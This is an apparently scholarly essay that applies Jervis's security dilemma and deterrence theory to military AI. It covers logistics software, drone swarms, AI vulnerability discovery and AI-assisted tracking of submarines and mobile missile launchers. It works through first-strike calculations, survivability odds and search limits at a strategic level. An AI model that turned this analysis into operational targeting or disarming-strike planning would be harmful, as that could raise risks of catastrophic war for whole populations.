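In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, a smaller but certain meal, the others get nothing. Jervis applied the story to states choosing between restraint and arms. In the tables below, each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Stag Hunt | B shows restraint | B arms |
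|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the top two outcomes change places, so each state would most like to be the only one with arms.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B shows restraint | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Reassurance can work if rivals face a Stag Hunt, but not if they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, a state that is sure of its rival's restraint does best to show restraint too. Only fear keeps the two from the outcome they both like most, so inspections and honest signals can help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, arming is better whatever the rival does, so a state that becomes certain of its rival's restraint has a chance to exploit it.

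Restraint can become worthwhile when the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated. Suppose each state would answer any betrayal by arming permanently. A state that betrays then gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. Jervis therefore thought the repeated game could be analysed much like the Stag Hunt.

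How much trust does restraint need? From one state's point of view there are four outcomes: both restrain (CC), only it arms (DC), both arm (DD) and only the rival arms (CD). The letters stand for cooperate and defect, with the state's own choice first. Let p be the probability that the rival will show restraint. The expected payoffs are:

- restraint: p × CC + (1 − p) × CD
- arming: p × DC + (1 − p) × DD

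Restraint is the better choice when the first sum is larger, which means that p × (CC − DC) must exceed (1 − p) × (DD − CD). Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

p > (DD − CD) / ((DD − CD) + (CC − DC))

DD − CD is what a state loses by holding back when its rival arms, and CC − DC is what it loses by arming when its rival holds back. With the Stag Hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both losses equal 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent. If being exploited becomes worse, so that CD falls from 1 to −7, the first loss rises to 9, the second stays at 1, and the threshold rises to 90 per cent. A government that thought its rival 80 per cent likely to hold back would hold back itself in the first case and arm in the second, although its opinion of the rival had not changed. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, CC − DC is negative, so a state does better by arming however likely its rival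 is to hold back.

Real governments do not have payoffs like these, so the formula is useful only for seeing which way a change pushes them. It supports Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The two camps could have agreed entirely about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the bomb, and the same is true of people arguing today about superintelligence.

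The rival has its own threshold under the same formula, and a state can lower it by making the rival less vulnerable. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a government that could survive a surprise attack had less reason to act on a false suspicion. This is Palme's argument in another form. Jervis acknowledged that a safer rival is harder to coerce and may take advantage of its safety to commit hostile acts elsewhere.

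Making war more terrible also helps, but only up to a point. If mutual breakdown becomes worse than being exploited, and each side still wants to exploit the other, the game turns into Chicken. Each side then makes commitments it cannot easily escape, or acts a little irrational, to convince the other that it will not back down. Much of nuclear deterrence works this way. A shared fear of disaster restrains both governments and gives each something to bargain with.

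### Attack, defence and the four worlds

Jervis thought two variables mattered most. One is the offence-defence balance, which he divided into two tests. The first, which affects arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that can attack. When defence is cheaper, a state can answer a build-up with a smaller one, its rival can answer that with a smaller one still, and the race dies out. The second test, which affects crises, is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

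The other variable is whether states can tell a rival's offensive forces from its defensive ones. If they can, states that seek only security can recognise one another, and they get warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons. They also have an obvious treaty to sign, a ban on those weapons. Jervis thought that a clear distinction came close to abolishing the dilemma, whereas a strong defence could only ease it.

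Critics have long doubted that offensive and defensive weapons can be distinguished. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that many weapons are clearly one or the other, even if the line between them is blurred. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon and offered some tests for telling them apart. Forts cannot move into a neighbour's territory, so a state that relies on them poses little threat. Limited range also suggests a defensive purpose, though less strongly. Weapons that work only by surprise are almost always for attack, as are those used mainly to break through barriers.

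Even then, a state that seeks only security may want offensive weapons to recover lost territory or help a distant ally. The United States faces this problem in Asia, where forces able to defend Taiwan or Japan must also be able to fight close to China.

The two variables together give four situations, which Jervis called worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
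| Rivals cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and pressure to strike first | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| Rivals can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; the build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis places most of history in the top right cell. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left, mainly because its leaders misunderstood their own weapons. They remembered Bismarck's short, victorious wars and expected the side that moved first to win, but machine guns and trenches gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if governments had understood this, Europe would have been in the doubly stable world, and each army would have rushed to its own trenches in the summer of 1914 instead of towards the enemy's. Between the wars Britain and France came to rely too heavily on defence,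 and Germany found a way round their defences.

Between nuclear powers, secure second-strike forces have much the same effect as a strong defence.

### Spirals, greed and the Cold War

Jervis had earlier set out two rival accounts of what happens when a state builds up its forces. In one, the spiral model, threats provoke the other side. Each government knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes the other side knows it too, so it takes the other's alarm as a sign of guilt. When the US Senate was considering the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said any nation that felt threatened should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". But a Soviet general with no aggressive plans could also have worried about an alliance of a dozen countries.

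In the deterrence model, concessions invite attack. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, lists its assumptions: the adversary badly wants to expand, the two sides have few interests in common, the adversary knows that the defender is peaceful, it sees concessions as weakness, and weakness in one place damages the defender's credibility everywhere. Germany in the 1930s fits these assumptions well. Jervis thought British leaders, who believed misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, applied the lesson of the spiral to Hitler, and that their policy "helped destroy Europe".

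The two models recommend opposite policies, and either policy can be disastrous against the wrong opponent. Glaser objected that greed and insecurity are separate traits, and that the models also leave out an important kind of opponent, a state with both. Threats may restrain such a state's greed but increase its fear, while concessions may reduce its fear but encourage its greed. The natural compromise is to favour forces that can defeat an attack without threatening one, although Glaser acknowledges that offensive forces do not always make an adversary less secure.

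Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) points out that a state seeking only security gains by weakening a greedy rival, so its preferences shift from those of the Stag Hunt to those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Randall Schweller went further and argued that once a greedy state exists there is no security dilemma, only an aggressor and its potential victims. He would be right if everyone knew which states were greedy, but usually they do not, and that uncertainty is enough to start a spiral. If B thinks A may already feel safe, and A then buys more weapons, B has some reason to suspect greed, even without bias. But Glaser also criticised the common habit of assuming the worst when the evidence is unclear. If a frightened state and a greedy one would be equally likely to buy a weapon, buying it is not evidence of greed.

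Jervis came to doubt that the Cold War, the most famous example of a security dilemma, was one. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) concluded that the conflict was at root a clash of social systems. Soviet leaders did not plan to conquer Western Europe, but they expected communism to spread and wanted to help it. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was, but they thought this impossible, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. To Moscow, this looked the same as expansion. Jervis called such a case a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might settle for safety but no available arrangement would make them feel safe. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls that when he asked what could count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not, Jervis answered with questions of his own.

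Part of his difficulty was that motives look different depending on how far back one traces them. Nikita Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba seem defensive if he was protecting Cuba and the Soviet Union. They seem offensive once one learns that he also wanted to put pressure on West Berlin, and defensive again if he wanted Berlin in order to prop up East Germany.

Jervis made a partial exception for weapons. He found that after the Soviet Union gained a secure second-strike capability in the mid-1960s, both governments kept building weapons mainly because they feared falling behind. Soviet armies in Europe were larger than they needed to be and organised for attack. This frightened the West into developing more nuclear options, which made the Soviet Union less safe. An earlier move to a defensive posture, of the kind Gorbachev eventually made, would have served Soviet interests. This supports the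 weaker form of common security. Reassurance could not have ended the Cold War while the two sides wanted incompatible things, but it could have made the arms competition cheaper and less dangerous. The United States and China also have disputes that are not caused by misunderstanding, above all over Taiwan. The security dilemma is most likely to apply to the military systems they build because of those disputes.

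### A logistics model that can choose targets

AI does not belong in any one of the four worlds, because it is a component of many different forces. Suppose an army trains a model for logistics, seemingly the most innocent military use of AI. The model predicts which units will run short of fuel and sends lorries by the safest roads, so it must combine maps, sensor reports and estimates of where the enemy is. With different instructions and access to other data, much the same system could rank the enemy's fuel depots as targets.

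Railways raised this problem in the nineteenth century. They carried grain and passengers in peacetime and armies in wartime, and diplomats spent years arguing about where rivals could build them. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a "defensive advantage" if only it built a line, Russia would gain an "offensive advantage" if only it did, and if both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. Its author recommended building and never considered that neither side might build, which would have saved both the money.

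Governments could see where a rival's railway went, and they worried most about lines with no commercial value, since only an army would want one. Russia also used a wider gauge than its neighbours, which hampered invasion by rail in either direction. Software offers few such clues about its purpose. A foreign observer may learn that an army has bought a logistics system, but will find it hard to see which data the system receives or what its operators use it for. Keeping supply software on a separate network from targeting data would be roughly equivalent to the Russian gauge, though a rival would need some way to confirm the separation.

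Better logistics probably helps attackers somewhat more than defenders. An advancing army has to supply itself over lengthening roads through hostile country, which has long protected defenders. Defenders also gain from better logistics, because they can move reserves more quickly to the place under attack. This case belongs in the top row of the table, nearer to the dangerous left-hand side than one might expect of logistics. The danger is modest as long as people choose targets slowly, using other sources of information. It grows if one system both finds a target and arranges the fuel and ammunition to hit it, because the rival then has less warning of an attack.

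### Drone swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate through software, so one operator can direct many of them and the group can keep operating after losing some. Which of the four worlds it fits depends mostly on its range, where its owner keeps it, and which side has to cross open ground.

The first example is a swarm of short-range drones on an island that expects an invasion. The invader's ships must cross open water, where they are easy to see and slow to turn back, and each drone may cost a tiny fraction of the ship it threatens. The drones cannot reach the invader's cities, and a rival can tell from their size and fuel that they are for coastal defence. This case is close to the doubly stable world, and the drones resemble the forces that supporters of non-offensive defence wanted for Europe in the 1980s.

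In longer-range drones, the same software can instead give attack the advantage by Jervis's first test. Suppose an attacker launches 500 drones that cost $20,000 each, and the defender's interceptors cost $100,000 each. The attacker spends $10 million, and the defender must spend at least $50 million to shoot them all down. Cheaper interceptors or guns could reverse the advantage within a year or two.

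Prices have misled analysts before. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early studies concluded that missiles costing about $20,000 had made tanks and aircraft too vulnerable to use in attack, and that defence was dominant again. Closer study raised doubts, and Jervis declined to say whether defence was dominant. One reason for caution was that Egypt had used its air defences, which seem purely defensive, to cover its own advance. A swarm that protects troops from aircraft could also cover an advance.

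How drones are stored also matters. Jervis observed that a weapon creates pressure to strike first if it is easy to destroy at its base and hard to stop after launch. A thousand drones in one warehouse fit that description, but if they are spread along a coast in small groups, their owner can wait. Hiding drones close to the enemy's bases does not reduce the pressure in the same way, because those drones depend on surprise. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from lorries deep inside Russia and hit bombers on their airfields. Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, but any state that has seen this done will wonder whether its rivals' lorries are carrying drones.

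A treaty could therefore count launchers or limit range, as the INF Treaty did for missiles. It would be much harder to limit how well drones coordinate, which determines whether 500 of them act as a swarm or individually.

### AI that finds software flaws

The third case, software flaws, has the best evidence. A flaw can let an intruder read, change or disable a system. Whoever finds the flaw can report it for repair, or keep it and use it. The search is the same either way, so an observer who sees only the search cannot tell whether its purpose is offence or defence.

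AI has become very good at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of flaws for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI.

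Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of software flaws. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to the volunteers and firms that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and use. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record and only 217 marked as fixed. Since September the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

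That comparison makes repair look worse than it is, partly because many of the findings are unconfirmed. By early October Anthropic's reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and the company said human checking was the bottleneck. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the record also omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Even so, maintainers have a real problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic service as not being vulnerabilities, and rejecting reports also takes time.

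Attackers have not exploited most of the software flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and it estimates that the exploited share of all flaws is holding steady at about 1.4 per cent. In July a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was helping research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But if the total number of flaws doubles and that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

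Google's figures show a similar trend. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, up from 11. Google evidently counts far more strictly than VulnCheck, so only the trend within each set of figures is of much use. The researchers attributed the rise mainly to faster attacks on flaws that already had a published patch. A skilled reader can work out the flaw from the patch, and AI may speed this up. Defenders therefore gain from AI only if they install patches before attackers have studied them.

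Large software companies can often do that within days, but a warship's control system or a power station may have to wait months for testing. The offence-defence balance in cyberspace is therefore likely to differ between systems, with defenders gaining where updates are quick and attackers where they are slow. Military systems will often be slow to update. These statistics are also a poor guide to the flaws that matter most between great powers, which are the ones that governments have found and kept secret. A secret flaw becomes useless once the other side repairs it, so a government that knows of one has a reason to use it early in a crisis.

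Some defensive uses are much easier to recognise. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model examine 25 open-source projects for ways to shrink their attack surface, the part of a program that an outsider can reach. Closing off code that nobody needs to expose gives its owner no new means of attack. Chinese and American organisations use much of the same open-source software, so a published repair that an American company pays for can also protect a hospital in Shanghai. A state that reports the flaws it finds makes its rival safer along with itself, which is the reverse of the security dilemma. It also gives up a chance to spy on that rival, and intelligence agencies will not always accept that loss.

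### What AI makes worse, what it eases and what nobody knows

AI worsens the dilemma most clearly by making military preparations easier to conceal. Jervis argued that offensive preparations give warning, but he assumed that they took a fair amount of time and could not be disguised. Software weakens both assumptions. A state can change what its drones or planning tools do with an overnight update, without building a new factory that a satellite could photograph. A cautious rival must then prepare for what a system could do after an update as well as for what it does now. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that armed forces already tend to judge one another by worst cases. In terms of the trust threshold, concealment lowers p because restraint is harder to see, and lowers CD because a deceived state may find out too late to catch up.

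Speed has a similar effect. If AI lets an attacker find and strike targets in minutes, a state that waits for clear evidence takes a greater risk, and by Jervis's second test the advantage begins to shift towards striking first. This would be true even if both governments were security seekers and each half believed that the other was too.

AI can also ease the dilemma. Jervis counted warning systems as purely defensive, and software that searches satellite pictures for massing troops makes it harder to prepare a surprise invasion and easier to confirm that a rival is showing restraint. Cheap short-range drones can make a small country harder to invade, much as mountains do. Software that is repaired automatically could in time lose many of the flaws that attackers rely on. But surveillance can also help an attacker, since a system that finds tanks near a border may be able to find missile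 launchers in a forest.

Reliability is harder to judge. A commander who doubts that an untested system will work in battle has a reason not to start a war with it. Unreliable AI may therefore deter its own user, but it can also fire on the wrong ship. According to CSET, sharing safety methods with a rival makes accidents less likely but may help the rival deploy its weapons sooner. The United States faced a similar choice in the Cold War, when it offered to share the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The case for sharing those locks was strong because they did not make warheads more destructive, whereas a method that prevents targeting errors also makes the weapon more effective.

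It is also unclear what leaders will believe. No two great powers have fought each other with these systems, so views about who would win rest on exercises, simulations, smaller wars and manufacturers' promises. Governments that expect AI to favor whoever attacks first will behave as Europe's did before 1914, whether or not they are right. Sharing the results of realistic tests could correct a mistaken expectation, but an army whose tests show that attacks fail has a reason to hide this from an enemy it might one day want to attack.

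## Nuclear deterrence when AI can find and track weapons

A government with a secure second strike can wait even when it fears a nuclear attack, because it could still retaliate afterward. If AI could find the hidden submarines and missiles that make waiting safe, it would undercut the main argument for relying on deterrence.

### What deterrence assumes

That argument has four premises:

1. Leaders weigh costs, and hold back from a war they expect to ruin their own country.
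2. Retaliation is certain enough that no attacker can count on escaping it.
3. The attacker believes that the victim would carry out the threat.
4. Both sides understand the threat alike, including what would trigger it.

If all four hold, neither side attacks, whatever it thinks of the other. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, thought nuclear weapons made caution almost automatic. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes his view that leaders need only "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". A general planning a conventional war can hope for luck or a weak enemy, but anyone can predict what a hundred warheads would do. Waltz concluded that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero".

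It is hard to make a nuclear threat believable, because a country that has already lost its cities gains little by destroying someone else's. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked out much of deterrence theory, held that the adversary must understand the threat, value what it puts at risk and find it credible, as Lonergan (2025) explains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. The adversary must also believe that complying will spare it, since a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Deterrence therefore requires some reassurance, which brings it closer to common security than people often assume.

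In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the American political scientist James Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Today the United States cannot safely invade North Korea and has not gotten it to give up its nuclear weapons.

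The other main evidence is that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives deterrence a central part in that success. Smaller wars between nuclear powers remain possible. In May 2025 India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan, and the two countries fought for several days.

The absence of nuclear war since 1949, when there were first two nuclear rivals, is weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war had been 3 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been about 10 per cent, so the record is fair evidence against a risk that high. The chance would have been 46 per cent with a risk of 1 per cent a year, and 93 per cent with a risk of 0.1 per cent. The record is therefore only twice as likely under a 0.1 per cent risk as under a 1 per cent risk,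 although the two imply very different futures. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because a complete failure of deterrence might leave few people to record it. Zatsepina adds that governments keep many nuclear crises secret, so the near misses known to historians, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, may be a fraction of the total.

### Vulnerability as cooperation

If a government could make itself less vulnerable to a rival but chooses not to, so that the rival need not fear a first strike, it is cooperating, even if neither side calls it that. The clearest case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which allowed each superpower to defend only two small areas, later reduced to one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the treaty as the result of both superpowers learning that mutual deterrence had to be deliberately maintained and that good missile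 defences could destroy it.

However, much of the vulnerability was involuntary. Neither country knew how to build a missile defence that worked, and the US Navy hunted Soviet submarines when it could. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Fearon thinks the withdrawal contributed to Russia's development of weapons that missile defences cannot stop, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean.

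Schelling and Morton Halperin had developed a theory of this kind of cooperation in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. The cooperation could be a treaty or an unspoken exchange of restraint. They left open whether it should reduce the number of weapons. By their definition, a state that moved its missiles from exposed airfields to submarines could be practising arms control, because it would have less reason to fire early in a crisis.

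Their position lies between the two camps. They kept the threat of retaliation, as believers in deterrence do, but they also thought the enemy's confidence in its own forces was worth protecting, as Palme later did. Supporters of the strong reading of common security object that this makes nuclear weapons permanent. Some military planners object that it gives up the chance to limit the damage if war comes anyway. The theory suggests asking whether each AI system protects a country's own retaliatory forces or helps to find the rival's, though often a system does both.

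### How to find a submarine

An attacker must search for a missile submarine, detect it, locate and identify it, track it, and hit it before it moves away. Disarming a rival requires doing this to every one of its missile submarines at about the same time.

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Passive sonar picks up the noise of machinery and propellers without giving away the listener, but modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in 2009. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but a submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the echo can reveal it. At their best, American listening arrays fixed to the seabed could place a submarine within a radius of about 97 kilometres, according to Finabel (2026), a research centre for European armies. That area is nearly the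 size of Belgium, so aircraft had to follow up with floating microphones and with magnetic detectors that work only at close range.

Better software still faces a statistical problem, which *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains. A detection system must decide whether each faint signal is a submarine or noise, perhaps millions of times an hour. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 100,000, it produces ten false alarms an hour, in an ocean that may hold only a few real targets. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but then it misses quiet submarines. AI can improve this trade-off but not remove it.

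The target also moves, so although a ship sweeping an area in strips can be sure of finding anything stationary, a submarine may slip into a strip already searched. The chance of finding a randomly moving target by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T) under a standard formula, where T is the time a full sweep takes. That is 63 per cent after one full sweep and 95 per cent after three, and it never reaches 100. A submarine is also easy to lose once found. At a quiet five knots, it could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres an hour after the last contact, and within almost 10,000 after six hours.

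AI might help most in finding submarines through data fusion, the combining of weak clues from different sensors. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and national security, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that software could compare sonar recordings with magnetic readings, intercepted signals and satellite radar images of the faint wake a submarine may leave on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the software found. Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough, because the drones have short endurance and limited communications, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them.

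Who benefits from better submarine tracking depends on geography. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, while Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay in "bastions", defended waters near home. Stefanick argues that new sensors will protect submarines in bastions before they threaten them, because a navy can install and maintain equipment far more easily off its own coast than off an enemy's.

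### Four submarines and a shared weakness

Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea, and an attacker destroys every one it finds. If the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each, independently of the others, its chance of finding all four is 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent, so at least one survives in about 94 per cent of cases. If the chance of finding each rises to 90 per cent, at least one survives in about 34 per cent of cases.

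How tempting would those odds be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile. Let q be the probability that the strike destroys everything, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of mounting the attack. If the alternative is peace, the prize must be worth more than

(I + (1 − q) × D) / q

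The table applies this to the four submarines, leaving out I.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance that at least one survives | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 15 times D |
| 90% | 34% | About half of D |
| 99% | 4% | About 4% of D |

Deterrence is therefore strong against a mediocre search and weakens quickly as the search becomes nearly perfect. Even in the bottom row, deterrence has some force. If retaliation would kill 50 million people, a 4 per cent chance of it means two million expected deaths. However, a leader who expected to be attacked anyway would accept worse odds.

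The 94 per cent depends on the four searches being independent, like four tosses of a coin. That is reasonable if finding a submarine is mostly luck, but wrong if all four submarines share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival has secretly discovered a method that exposes them all, and that without it the chance of finding each is 37.5 per cent. Each submarine still faces a 50 per cent chance of discovery overall, but the chance that at least one survives drops from 94 to 78 per cent. Building more submarines hardly helps, because the shared weakness keeps that chance from ever exceeding 80 per cent. If the searches were independent, twelve submarines would raise it to 99.98 per cent.

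Something similar happened in the Cold War. According to CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, American forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments from the early 1960s to the late 1970s and were prepared to attack them. The submarines were all too noisy. The Soviet Union learned how serious this problem was from an American spy ring led by John Walker, and then built quieter submarines. The Soviet navy had overestimated its own safety for years, yet the United States did not attack. Winter-Levy thinks the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, which also included missiles on land.

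A mixture of weapons is therefore better protection than a large number of one kind, because submarines, bombers and missiles on lorries usually fail for different reasons. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would threaten it most. AI could give different weapons a common weakness, because the same radar satellites might look for submarine wakes and for lorries, and the same software might analyse the data on both.

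### Missiles on lorries

Russia and China put some of their long-range missiles on large vehicles, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move when they expect nobody to be watching. AI is better suited to finding these vehicles than to finding submarines, because the United States probably already has more satellite images than its analysts can study, and China displays its launchers in parades, where they are photographed.

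Satellites have also become much cheaper. A French imaging satellite of the late 1980s cost $200 million and could make out objects about 10 metres across, while a current commercial one costs under $5 million and can make out objects half a metre across (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). Planet operates 21 of the newer satellites, which can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and plans to increase that to 30 times a day.

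Thirty images a day of a mobile launcher still leave average gaps of 48 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 32 kilometres in that time, so the attacker would have to search about 3,200 square kilometres if it could go in any direction. With a five-minute gap, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. The attacker could then cover that area with nuclear warheads, as most published models of such an attack assume. Even with continuous coverage, a missile that takes half an hour to arrive would need an updated target location in flight if the launcher moved.

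A country hiding mobile weapons has inexpensive countermeasures, including decoys, more netting and faster driving. In a war, it could also attack the satellites searching for its weapons. Some of the same technology also helps the hiding country. Fetter and Sankaran point out that large numbers of small satellites could replace the few big ones that now warn of an attack and carry orders, which would make a nuclear command system harder to disable.

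Hiding mobile missiles has worked less well in recent wars. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's mobile missile launchers, using years of intelligence work and drones it had smuggled into the country. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports Israel's claim that it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of the total. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 missiles, and the next waves contained only tens. But two-thirds of the launchers survived, which would be disastrous for an attacker if they carried nuclear weapons.

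CSIS also modelled an American nuclear strike on China in the 2030s and found that only two or three of China's silo-based missiles would survive. If China's mobile missiles were already on high alert, at most 22 launchers would be left, with fewer than 30 working warheads. China's current missile submarines are about 100 times noisier than American ones, and China normally has only one on patrol. Stefanick is less sure that these submarines are easy targets. He cites a retired American naval intelligence officer who testified in 2018 that the United States could not be certain of finding them in a crisis. Newer Chinese submarines are probably quieter.

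These results come mainly from the accuracy of American warheads and where China keeps its missiles, with little contribution from AI. CSIS thinks an attack would still be very dangerous for the United States, which would have to keep half its arsenal in reserve against Russia. Thirty warheads could also destroy many American cities. Chinese planners will still notice that much depends on a few launchers, and that a modest improvement in American tracking would matter a great deal.

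### Forecasts for the next twenty years

Most of the detailed studies predict that submarines will remain safe. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that it does so gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick reaches the same conclusion for the next 20 years and beyond.

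Fearon argues that, whatever sensors the attacker has, a disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right on the first attempt, with no way to rehearse against the real target. Even a very intelligent machine could not reliably estimate the probability of success, because it would have no data from earlier attempts. The defender can also add uncertainty by using decoys or choosing patrol routes at random. If submarines could be tracked throughout the oceans, the United States could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

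An attacker might try to block the order to retaliate instead of destroying the weapons. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible way to do this, perhaps to delay a response while other forces hunt for launchers. But this too is impossible to test safely, since a trial run could look like the start of a war. Countries have also prepared for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch missiles if its command was destroyed.

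Pimpale (2026) makes the strongest case on the other side in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that second-strike forces are safe because a disarming attack has always been too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth for the country that leads in it. That country could then afford radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, fleets of underwater drones to follow what they find, and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors to stop any missiles that survive. If a missile costs $1 million, defence is hopeless with $10 million interceptors, but $100,000 interceptors would reverse the advantage.

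The company accounts Pimpale uses do not quite support a tenfold saving. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production, and he argues that components would also cost less because much of their price pays for design and testing. That is plausible, but the advantage would shrink if the rival was only a year or two behind in AI. His wider point still holds, because a country cannot rely on a countermeasure that works in principle if it cannot afford it in time.

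Defenders generally have a problem with time, because AI could improve detection faster than they can replace their weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines, begun in 2020, is due for completion in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. In *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Before the last of the twelve planned submarines first went on patrol, the science would already be 50 years beyond what its designers expected at the end of its life. This is a thought experiment, but it shows the limits of the reassuring studies. Stefanick and Sanchez reason from known physics and sensors, so their forecasts are least reliable if AI discovers something new.

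Perry World House argues that how fast militaries adopt AI matters more than how fast AI improves, and that adoption takes years. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Slow adoption probably hurts an attacker more than a defender, because the attacker must make satellites, drones, software and missiles work together almost perfectly, while the defender can gain a good deal from netting and decoys.

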